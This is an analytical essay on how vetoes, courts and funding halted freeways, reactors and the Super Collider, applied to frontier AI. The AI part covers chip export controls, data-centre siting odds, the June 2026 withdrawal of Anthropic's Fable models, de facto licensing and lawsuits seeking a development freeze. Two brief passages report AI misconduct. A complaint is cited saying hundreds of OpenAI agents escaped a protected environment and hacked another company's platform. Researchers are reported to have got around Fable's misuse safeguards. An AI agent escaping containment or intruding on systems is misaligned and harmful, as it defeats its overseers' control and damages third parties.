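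In 2025 the White House also withdrew the government-wide regulations that had guided these reviews since 1978 and left each agency to write its own procedures. That July, Congress let developers get a full statement within a year by paying a fee of 125 per cent of the review's expected cost. Opponents can still sue, and section 4(f) still protects parks from federally funded roads. But a lawsuit over a topic missing from a long statement is now much less likely to delay a project for years than it was in the 1970s.

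### Reactors in four democracies

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares the 1970s protests against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The protesters made similar arguments and drew support from similar groups, but their results differed. Kitschelt explained the difference by how open each state was to new demands and how strong it was at carrying out its own decisions. A country with many parties, an independent parliament and easy access for campaigners counted as open. A state with centralised power, control over the energy industry and courts that seldom interfered counted as strong.

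The average delays come from his figures for reactors due for completion between 1976 and 1980, as they stood in 1984:

| Country | New demands | Carrying out policy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |

Reactor delays were more closely related to the state's strength than to its openness. Sweden's state was open, but its reactors were only about two years late, while the delays in closed West Germany were more than twice as long. Openness affected how people protested. Swedish and American campaigners worked mostly through parties, hearings, lawsuits and votes, while French and West German campaigners turned more often to confrontation.

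The best-known West German confrontation was at Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people near the French border. German History in Documents and Images' *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl (1975)* describes plans for four units of 1,300 megawatts each, which would have been the largest nuclear station in the world. Local people had objected through official channels since 1973. On 18 February 1975, soon after construction began, some 300 of them walked onto the site. According to the Environment & Society Portal, most were middle-aged farmers and wine growers, and they stopped every machine within an hour.

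Police cleared the site two days later, but a much larger crowd soon took it back. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the authorities suspended the building licence in March, and the utility failed to get the suspension overturned. The occupiers left in 1976, after the state government promised not to restart work until a court had ruled. In March 1977 an administrative court banned construction because of shortcomings in the design, giving no weight to local opinion.

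In 1982 a higher court overturned the lower court's ban on the Wyhl nuclear plant. The state government could then have gone ahead, but in 1983 its premier, Lothar Späth, announced that the region did not need the plant yet, and nobody ever built it. This fits Kitschelt's finding that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence, which is why he thought other scholars had overrated lawsuits. The occupation and the lower court had delayed the plant for eight years, by which time politicians no longer wanted to fight for it.

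In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi objects that Kitschelt's scheme mixes a country's formal institutions with whichever parties and alliances happen to be powerful. Judging by institutions alone, Kriesi classes West Germany as fairly open because of its federal structure and strong courts, while Kitschelt classes it as closed. If two careful scholars can classify the same country in opposite ways, the classification does not explain much by itself. Kriesi agrees that weak states give opponents more chances of a veto, but adds that such states are bad at carrying out anything new, so protesters there can stop a policy more easily than they can obtain one.

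Another problem is that nearly all such studies compare four countries or fewer, usually drawn from the same four, as Kolb notes in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. With so few cases, several explanations can fit equally well. Kolb also criticizes the studies for regularly leaving out public opinion and divisions among politicians and business leaders. His own comparison of 18 countries finds that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, these divisions, and how realistic the movement's goals were.

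A wider set of countries does weaken the link between veto points and results. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, compare the share of electricity that eight governments in 1974 planned to get from nuclear power with the share they had reached by 1988:

| Country | Planned in 1974 | Reached by 1988 | Part of plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 132% |
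| France | 68% | 70% | 103% |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | 84% |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 11% |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | 0% |

Switzerland built most of the nuclear power it had planned, even though it has referendums, a federal system and, by Kriesi's account, the most open state of the four he studied. The Netherlands built almost none, although its state is centralised and Kriesi thinks opponents had no real veto there. The shortfalls also had causes other than protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak accept that Britain's came mainly from trouble inside the nuclear industry, and slower growth in electricity demand probably reduced plans in other countries. But they think most programmes outside Britain would have gone roughly to plan without opposition.

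Kriesi explains the Dutch case by arguing that a strong state can also choose to concede. It has the power to ignore its critics, but it can act quickly if it decides to satisfy them. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Dutch government was choosing a site for two new nuclear stations and an election was weeks away. Although no court or council forced it to, the government postponed the decision and ordered new studies of whether the stations were safe and necessary.

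## Who can say no to frontier AI

The Dutch government could shelve its two planned reactors because nobody could build them without its consent. American law has no general rule of that kind for AI, so a company can train and release a model without asking any official. Veto points protect the status quo, which in this case is developers' freedom to go ahead. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm.

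Developers still depend on things that other people can withhold:

| Input | Who can refuse | Legal ground | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | The US, Dutch and Taiwanese governments; a few manufacturers | Export-control law; a seller's choice of customers | Yes, against buyers in China |
| Sites and power | County boards, city councils, state regulators, electricity companies | Zoning, pollution and utility law | Yes, for particular sites |
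| Models | The developer; the US Commerce Department; possibly a court | Ownership; export-control law; consumer and competition law | Yes, for 19 days in June 2026 |
| Money | Shareholders and lenders | None needed | Not enough to hold down spending by the largest companies |

### Chips

Chips have the fewest suppliers of any of these inputs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A refusal by either would affect every developer at once.

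The American government's power here comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies under a 2018 statute. The bureau can send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

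These powers cover exports, so they don't let the department refuse chips to an American company's data centre in Indiana. Washington has used them mainly to keep China behind, which may slow frontier AI in one country while encouraging it in another. The Biden administration wrote a wider rule, which capped chip exports country by country and put the parameters of some models under control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, complaining that it "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

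Ordinary opponents can't use the chip veto, because no official has to hold a hearing before ASML ships a machine to Taiwan. Control of the chip supply would greatly help governments limit AI together, but only if they already wanted to.

### One willing county

The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and many of them can refuse a data centre, but only within their own borders.

If a road needs the consent of ten counties and each is 80 per cent likely to agree, it has about an 11 per cent chance of approval. A data centre needs only one willing county. If a developer considers ten counties and each is only 20 per cent likely to accept, the chance that all ten refuse is also about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10), so the developer has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts.

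Opponents gain surprisingly little by becoming more persuasive. If they halved each county's chance of accepting a site to 10 per cent, the developer would still find one about 65 per cent of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that all ten sites are usable, that the developer needs only one, and that each county decides on its own. Where those assumptions fail, local refusals are more likely to stop the developer from building.

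Electricity is the most immediate limit. If only three of the ten counties can offer a large enough grid connection, the chance of finding a willing one falls to 49 per cent. Developers can get round a weak grid by generating their own power, but gas turbines need air permits, which another body can refuse. In Mississippi the civil rights organisation NAACP has sued Elon Musk's xAI, alleging that it built dozens of turbines for a data centre without the relevant permits.

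A large developer also needs more than one campus. If it needs three of the ten counties to accept, its chance of getting them is only 32 per cent. Rival developers are looking at many of the same places, which further reduces its options.

A statewide rule removes many sites at once. If five of the ten counties are in a state that bans large data centres, the developer's chance of finding a site falls from 89 to 67 per cent. State moratoria have this effect, and a state regulator could do the same by refusing to let utilities connect very large customers.

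Counties may also tend to refuse together. Suppose the national mood is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and each county accepts with a probability of 5 per cent in a hostile year and 35 per cent in a friendly one. The average is still 20 per cent, but the developer's chance of finding a site drops to about 69 per cent. If all ten counties always made the same choice, that chance would be 20 per cent. Freeway opposition did spread like this, from San Francisco in 1959 to several dozen cities by the mid-1960s.

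Ten is a small number of candidates, though. If thirty counties each had an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be above 99 per cent. A developer can improve the odds by offering more tax revenue or quieter equipment, or by looking abroad. Each refusal then mainly sets the developer back by the months spent on it, which matters to companies that expect to go from empty land to a working campus in under two years.

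### The withdrawal of June 2026

The most far-reaching refusal of 2026 concerned a federal order rather than land. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the Trump administration worked on an order about examining such models before release. It cancelled a signing ceremony in May, hours before the start. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, attributes this to reported phone calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Some also feared that voluntary review could become compulsory licensing.

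Twelve days later, on 2 June, President Trump signed a softer version. It asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft. Tom's Hardware reported that the National Security Agency and two other agencies were to build a classified test to decide which models qualified. The order explicitly stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

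Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

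The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

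Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several of its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's findings. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

The department's legal footing was uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreign national. It also cited a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

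Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the exporter "releases" it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but does not see the model's parameters or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was insufficient.

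One argument for the department was that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the model, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Rozenshtein adds that some individual answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could also be controlled technology. He found the legal theory plausible but the facts unclear.

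No court settled the matter while the models were offline. A startup, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in late June, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June, which probably left a judge little to decide. Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after the company agreed to security commitments. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for the tests. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless programming requests.

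### Whether the government now licenses models

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participating companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared their names, and added that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

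The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations.

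In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers and who may see the rules. He argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and has shown what can happen to a company that resists. On this view, OpenAI agreed to wait because it had watched Anthropic lose its newest products two weeks earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 release.

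Lawyers have good reason to hesitate to call this licensing, because a licensing system normally rests on a statute that makes it illegal to go ahead without a licence. Just Security, another legal site, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that Congress had not authorised. But a company selling a new model loses money every day it is offline, so it may accept a few conditions rather than wait months to win a case. Two models went offline because of the June letter well before any judge could review it. In practice, a developer whose model worries the government now has strong reasons to ask permission before releasing it.

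This arrangement has caused only modest delays. It held back Anthropic's models for less than three weeks and a general release of GPT-5.6 for about two, and neither company had to stop training. The government was concerned about cyberattacks, not the pace of AI.

The secrecy also keeps outsiders from using the arrangement. Campaigners who think a model is dangerous and companies that think the government has treated them unfairly have no published standard to cite and no hearing where they can make their case. Conner also worries about favouritism, since the president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

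In July, House lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, as long as the government discloses them and courts can review them.

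Any such power would be weaker against open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right choke points. The Constitution may also limit such power. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether parameters count as speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case they do.

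### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. This is much more than the government had asked for.

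The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including using AI systems to improve AI systems and developing AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental work.

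Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a protected environment and hacked into another company's platform. The plaintiffs quote the chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's filing to the securities regulator, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

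The suit faces several obstacles in California law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits might qualify. They would have to show that they spent resources countering these particular practices, apart from the cost of the lawsuit.

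The plaintiffs also have to show that the practice is unlawful or unfair. An "unlawful" claim depends on a violation of some other law, and no American statute forbids training a very capable model. Computer-crime laws may cover the July hacking, but an order against hacking would not stop development. An "unfair" claim is more flexible, though courts will not use it to forbid something the legislature has clearly permitted. In 2025 California required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the companies can argue that lawmakers chose disclosure over a ban. The plaintiffs can answer that requiring companies to disclose a danger doesn't give them permission to create it.

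Even a sympathetic judge would have to decide which models count as advanced, how long the freeze lasts, and how to check that five companies are obeying it. California judges may decline cases under this law that would involve them in complicated economic policy. The companies would probably also argue that national security is the federal government's responsibility, and that a freeze would not apply to their Chinese competitors.

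Opponents of the Memphis freeway and the Calvert Cliffs reactors won in court by asking for less than the November plaintiffs do. In both cases, Congress had already told an agency what to do, and the projects were delayed because the agency hadn't done it. The November plaintiffs have no comparable statute or agency, so they need the judge to order the halt directly.

Developers could also refuse on their own, and some have. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models to selected partners because of what attackers could do with them. Some chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Agreeing to slow down together is legally riskier. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI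 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Within two months, some of the same companies faced both this suit and another demanding that they stop development.

### Efforts to take vetoes away

During these disputes, the federal government was also trying to reduce the number of points at which someone could refuse a project. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres, generally those needing more than 100 megawatts. It told agencies to find exemptions from environmental review, speed up air and water permits, and offer federal land. It also encouraged them to treat a project as outside the National Environmental Policy Act if federal money covered less than half the cost.

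The order makes the Calvert Cliffs strategy harder to repeat, but it applies only to federal requirements. Many data centres stand on private land and need few federal permits, and a president's order does not overrule a county's zoning decision.

The Justice Department has gone further in the Mississippi case. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, so the NAACP could object in court without relying on any official. The department intervened to end the suit, which it had never before done in a citizen suit against a private company, according to Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026) in *Rational Security*.

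The administration has had less success against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national law to override them. He told them to leave states their powers over data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, so the proposed law would have left most local siting vetoes in place.

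An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress has to override it, or a court has to strike it down. The June 2026 order did not address overriding state AI laws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. By mid-November Congress had still not regulated AI, and the Democrats, who had just won control of it, were stressing the need to do so. Their position makes Congress less likely to pass a law that only removes state rules, though a compromise could combine an override with national safety rules.

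### Local and national vetoes

A city council could stop a freeway because the road had to go through that city, but when a local government refuses a data center, it mostly affects where the computers go. Only national governments have vetoes that can affect the whole frontier AI industry. The Commerce Department exercised one in a few hours on a Friday evening, taking Fable away from its users.

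National vetoes serve opponents poorly, however. Freeway campaigners could reach the people who could veto a road by collecting signatures or finding a statute a judge would enforce. In June 2026, by contrast, the government acted on information from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A few weeks earlier, calls from technology leaders had helped weaken the order. The administration holds the strongest veto, but it also wants the United States to lead the world in AI, so it has used that veto only briefly and for a narrow purpose. The veto also doesn't extend to Chinese developers.

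Local fights can still influence national decisions, as suburban protests over missile sites did in 1969. Conner thinks growing public distrust of AI is showing up as anger at data centres, which would give members of Congress a similar reason to listen. But the government responded to the 1969 protests by moving the missiles and keeping the programme. Congress could respond to angry counties in a similar way, by steering data centres towards less populated places without restricting the models.

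## Who pays, and who can stop paying

A project can end without any official refusing it, because the people paying for it stop, as Congress did with the supersonic airliner.

How easily a project can be halted depends on who pays for it, who can withdraw the money, and who bears the loss if it stops. These are often different groups. Drivers across the United States paid for most of each Interstate through fuel taxes, but a state could refuse a segment, and until 1973 the loss fell mainly on the place that had refused.

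### Ninety per cent of the bill

For a $100 million Interstate segment, the federal government paid $90 million and the state paid $10 million. A state that refused the segment saved $10 million but gave up $90 million in federal money, which could then help build Interstates elsewhere. Its drivers still paid the same federal fuel tax.

Suppose the road would cost $100 million, save drivers time worth $60 million and do $30 million of harm to the people beside it. The net benefit before construction costs is $30 million, so the road is a bad use of the country's money. But the state pays only $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. Refusing would make sense for the state only if the harm passed $50 million. A state paying the whole cost would refuse the road even if it harmed nobody.

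The same formula made it cheap for states to improve a road. Brooks and Liscow (2021) explain in *Infrastructure Costs* that states faced broadly no cap on spending on an approved route, as long as federal officials agreed and the state could cover the bills until Washington repaid it. If neighbours demanded $20 million of extra bridges and noise walls, the state paid $2 million. State engineers therefore had strong reason to resist cancelling a road but much less reason to resist changing it.

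### The 1973 swap

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973 reduced what a city lost by refusing a highway. A governor and the local governments concerned could jointly ask the Secretary of Transportation to withdraw an unbuilt urban Interstate segment, and he could agree if the network would still connect without it. The area could then spend the federal share of the segment's estimated cost, $90 million in the example above, on public transport. To be worth choosing, the road now had to be better than the best public transport that similar money could buy.

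Earlier attempts to combine road and transit money had failed. Parker (1991), in *Major Proposals to Restructure the Highway Program*, writes that the Nixon administration wanted to merge federal transit grants with a fund for urban roads in 1972. Highway groups did not want "their money" to pay for transit, and transit groups expected roads to take nearly all of the combined fund. The swap threatened both sides less. The Federal Highway Administration notes that the replacement transit money came from general taxation, so it took nothing from the trust fund that held the fuel taxes.

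Congress soon improved the terms. From 1974 the value of a withdrawn road rose with construction costs, and from 1976 an area could spend the money on other roads as well as transit. Congress later set a deadline of 30 September 1983 for nearly all withdrawals.

The dates of the 50 approvals suggest that these terms mattered. The government approved six withdrawals up to early May 1976, while only transit projects qualified. It approved 42 more by the deadline, eight of them in the final month. *The Interstate Highway Trade-In Process* (1982), a U.S. Department of Transportation study of 24 urban areas, describes how Cleveland's regional planning agency considered giving up Interstate 490 in the mid-1970s but found that local governments would not accept money for transit alone. The agency and the mayor of Portland, Oregon, lobbied Congress to allow road projects too, and Cleveland traded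 in the freeway in 1979.

Some of the withdrawn roads would never have opened anyway, so the swap only changed where the money went. Philadelphia officials, for example, gave up the Cobbs Creek Expressway in 1974 partly because they saw little chance of ever building it.

### Boston refused before it could trade

Engineers wanted to run an Interstate called the Inner Belt through crowded parts of Boston, Cambridge and Somerville. By one estimate it would have removed about 3,800 homes. By 1970 the state had already taken 775 homes and more than 150 acres for another road, the Southwest Expressway. Residents had seen what an earlier toll road did to neighbourhoods on its way into the centre, and by 1969 opponents from across the region had formed a single coalition. Outer suburbs and many businesses still wanted the roads.

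In February 1970 Governor Francis Sargent, on a task force's advice, halted highway construction inside Route 128, the ring road around Boston. A new planning team spent the next two years restudying each corridor. Sargent's transportation secretary, Alan Altshuler, favoured a combined expressway and rail line to the southwest, but in 1972 Sargent cancelled the main roads and chose transit.

When Sargent refused the roads, Massachusetts had no guarantee that it would keep the money. The 1968 law let a state move mileage to another Interstate route, which did not help a city that wanted trains. State officials and Congressman Tip O'Neill therefore lobbied for the swap, and in May 1974 Boston became the first area to use it. Sargent cannot have refused the roads because of the swap, but his refusal helps explain why other cities got it.

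The trade turned out to be a good deal for Boston. The federal share of its withdrawn roads was worth $637.7 million when the government approved the trade, and adjustments for construction costs raised the final value to $1.538 billion. About 94 per cent went to transit. The money paid for most of a 3.7-mile subway extension beyond Harvard Square and much of the work to move another line into the southwest corridor. Local officials insisted on spending the money where the roads would have gone. The U.S. Department of Transportation study found no other area that restricted its replacement projects this way.

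### Portland knew what it would get

The Mount Hood Freeway would have run about five miles through southeast Portland and destroyed some 1,750 homes. Residents sued, and a federal judge ordered the state to hold new hearings. The county commission withdrew its support in February 1974 and the city council did the same in July, both within a year of the 1973 Act. In 1975 Governor Bob Straub asked the federal government to approve the freeway's withdrawal, and it did so in May 1976.

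Portland's officials, unlike Sargent, knew they could refuse the road without losing the federal money for it, so Portland is better evidence that the swap influenced the decision. But the lawsuit, new environmental rules and a governor who favoured transit also weighed against the road, so we can't tell whether Portland would have refused it without the Act.

Portland used some of the money to build its famous light-rail line, which opened in 1986. But of the $517.8 million it received for this withdrawal and two smaller ones, $342.2 million went to road projects and $174.4 million to transit, according to the Federal Highway Administration. To get the line built, Portland and its neighbours also gave up eight years of their ordinary federal money for urban roads, and in return the state paid most of the local share. Cities that stopped a freeway this way could still build other roads, and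 usually did. Outside Boston, Philadelphia and Washington, 71 per cent of the replacement money committed by mid-1982 was for highways.

### What the neighbours' demands cost

If the 90 per cent federal share made concessions cheap for states, Interstates should have become more expensive once residents had more power to ask for concessions. Brooks and Liscow matched each state's yearly Interstate spending, taken from government reports, to the miles that opened from 1958 to 1993, leaving out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C. In 2016 dollars, a new mile cost $8.5 million on average in 1958–63 and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s, nearly three times as much. The rise began around 1970.

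Brooks and Liscow conclude that spending per mile rose because states were putting more into each mile. Allowing for slope, water, population density and fixed differences between states hardly changed the rise, so it does not seem to come from states leaving the hardest miles until last. Construction wages and materials prices rose too little to explain it, and land and early engineering together took less than 18 per cent of spending in most years.

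They suspect that costs rose partly because of "citizen voice", their term for the laws, court rulings and social movements that gave residents more influence over public projects from the late 1960s. Growth in land-use lawsuits accounts statistically for 38 per cent of the increase in their main analysis, although their introduction puts it at about a quarter. Before 1970, a state's roads cost no more when they ran through richer areas. By the late 1970s, an extra $9,000 in median family income was associated with about $7.3 million more in cost per mile. The roads also curved more, and more of them ran on elevated structures. From the mid-1970s, builders put up noise walls, which had barely existed before.

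The state built one leg of Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit in the 1960s, simply and with little resistance. Another leg, built in the 1980s, cost three times as much. It threatened to split a mostly Jewish community, which fought it for decades. The state eventually sank the whole leg below ground level, covered parts of it with three plazas 700 feet long, and hired a rabbi as a consultant.

Americans were also getting richer, which weakens this explanation. Rising incomes and house prices account for 53 per cent of the cost increase, and richer people may simply be willing to pay for better roads. Adding the lawsuits raises that figure only to 65 per cent. Brooks and Liscow call their evidence suggestive, and they could not measure some other possible causes, such as the loss of economies of scale as the programme wound down.

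Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe (2024), in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, found that the price of new lane-miles at least doubled between 1994 and 2008. Building more in cities or on environmentally sensitive land did not explain the rise, and neither did union labour. They speculate that builders may have been adding extras, perhaps because the politics of planning had changed.

Congress kept paying for the Interstate network. In 1956 officials expected it to cost the federal government $192 billion in 2016 dollars, but it cost more than $504 billion and took over forty years to finish.

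### A project that needs a vote every year

A dedicated tax funded the Interstates, but the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator the government was building in Texas, depended on Congress voting to fund it each year. As with other approvals in series, the risk compounds, so a project that needs ten yearly votes, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, wins all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

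*Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) published within days of the collider's cancellation, puts escalating cost first among the reasons for it. Early estimates were a little over $4 billion, and by 1989 officials were already discussing technical problems that could add 30 per cent. On 19 October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 to end the project, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). The Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* reported that the Senate passed the final bill by 89 votes to 11, and that $640 million meant for construction would go towards closing out contracts. The federal government and Texas had already spent about $2 billion.

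Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider without pressure from a neighbourhood revolt. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that the machine was too big for American physicists to manage and that a smaller one would have been much easier to build. Some of the best-known critics were physicists in other fields, who thought the collider was taking money from their own research. But funding for other areas of physics did not increase after the cancellation, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*. Congress had no rule like the 1973 swap to reserve the money for them.

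The main winner was CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose Large Hadron Collider became the only candidate for a new machine of this kind. CERN's members pay under an international agreement, so one parliament could not end the project with a single vote. American physicists lobbied for a bigger part in the collider, and its experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012. Stopping the American machine probably delayed that discovery and certainly moved it to Europe.

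### Reactors and the customers who repaid them

Utilities built American nuclear plants largely with borrowed money and recovered the cost from their customers. When a plant opened, state regulators decided how much of its cost the company could add to electricity bills, and they could reject spending they considered wasteful. In many states the company could charge customers little or nothing for a plant before it opened, so interest accumulated during construction.

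That made delay expensive. American reactors in Kitschelt's comparison ran an average of 86 months late. If a utility borrows $1 billion and pays nothing back for 86 months, it owes about $2 billion at 10 per cent interest and about $1.4 billion at 5 per cent.

Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, including every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. People still disagree about how much protest contributed. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in a decade, but growth fell by more than half after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities had ordered more plants than they needed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, cancelled eight of its 17 planned reactors between 1982 and 1984 after demand fell short of its forecasts. Interest rates reached record levels around 1980, and after the 1979 accident at Three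 Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators demanded expensive changes to plants still under construction.

Protesters and the industry's defenders both have reasons to give protest a large share of the credit or blame. Lawsuits did delay plants, and safety campaigners pressed for stricter rules. But the causes compounded one another, because a year's delay cost much more at 1980 interest rates and weak demand made it easier to abandon a plant, so there is no sensible way to assign each cause a percentage of the cancellations. Weak demand seems the most essential cause, since a utility that badly needed the electricity would have had a reason to absorb the higher costs.

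Opponents sometimes targeted a project's funding. At the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the site in 1977, and construction continued. The next year the state's voters replaced a governor who supported charging customers for the plant before it opened, and in 1979 the legislature banned such charges. The utility building the plant then had to borrow more. It abandoned one of the two reactors and went bankrupt in 1988, although the other reactor opened in 1990.

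The losses from cancelled reactors did not always fall on the people who made the decision. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two abandoned reactors, and the bondholders lost most of their money. Elsewhere customers paid, including on Long Island, where the Shoreham plant was finished but never went into commercial service.

### The money behind frontier AI

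The largest AI builders pay for data centres mainly out of the profits of their other businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and cloud computing. In August 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave would together spend about $785 billion on capital projects that year and close to $1 trillion in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, Fortune). The first four companies' own October forecasts are consistent with the 2026 total. That total is more than the federal government spent on all the Interstates, which was roughly $700 billion in today's money.

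Moody's also put the six companies' data centre lease commitments at more than $1.2 trillion. A lease commitment is a promise to pay rent for years, often on a building that does not exist yet. It works much like a debt, because the tenant owes the rent even if AI earns less than expected. If the tenant cannot pay, the landlord and its lenders lose money.

Some deals spread the loss more widely. In October 2025 Meta set up a $27 billion venture for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 per cent of it, and Meta owns the rest and rents the campus. The first lease lasts only four years, so Meta can stop paying sooner than a normal owner could. But it promised to compensate the investors if it left and the campus had lost too much value.

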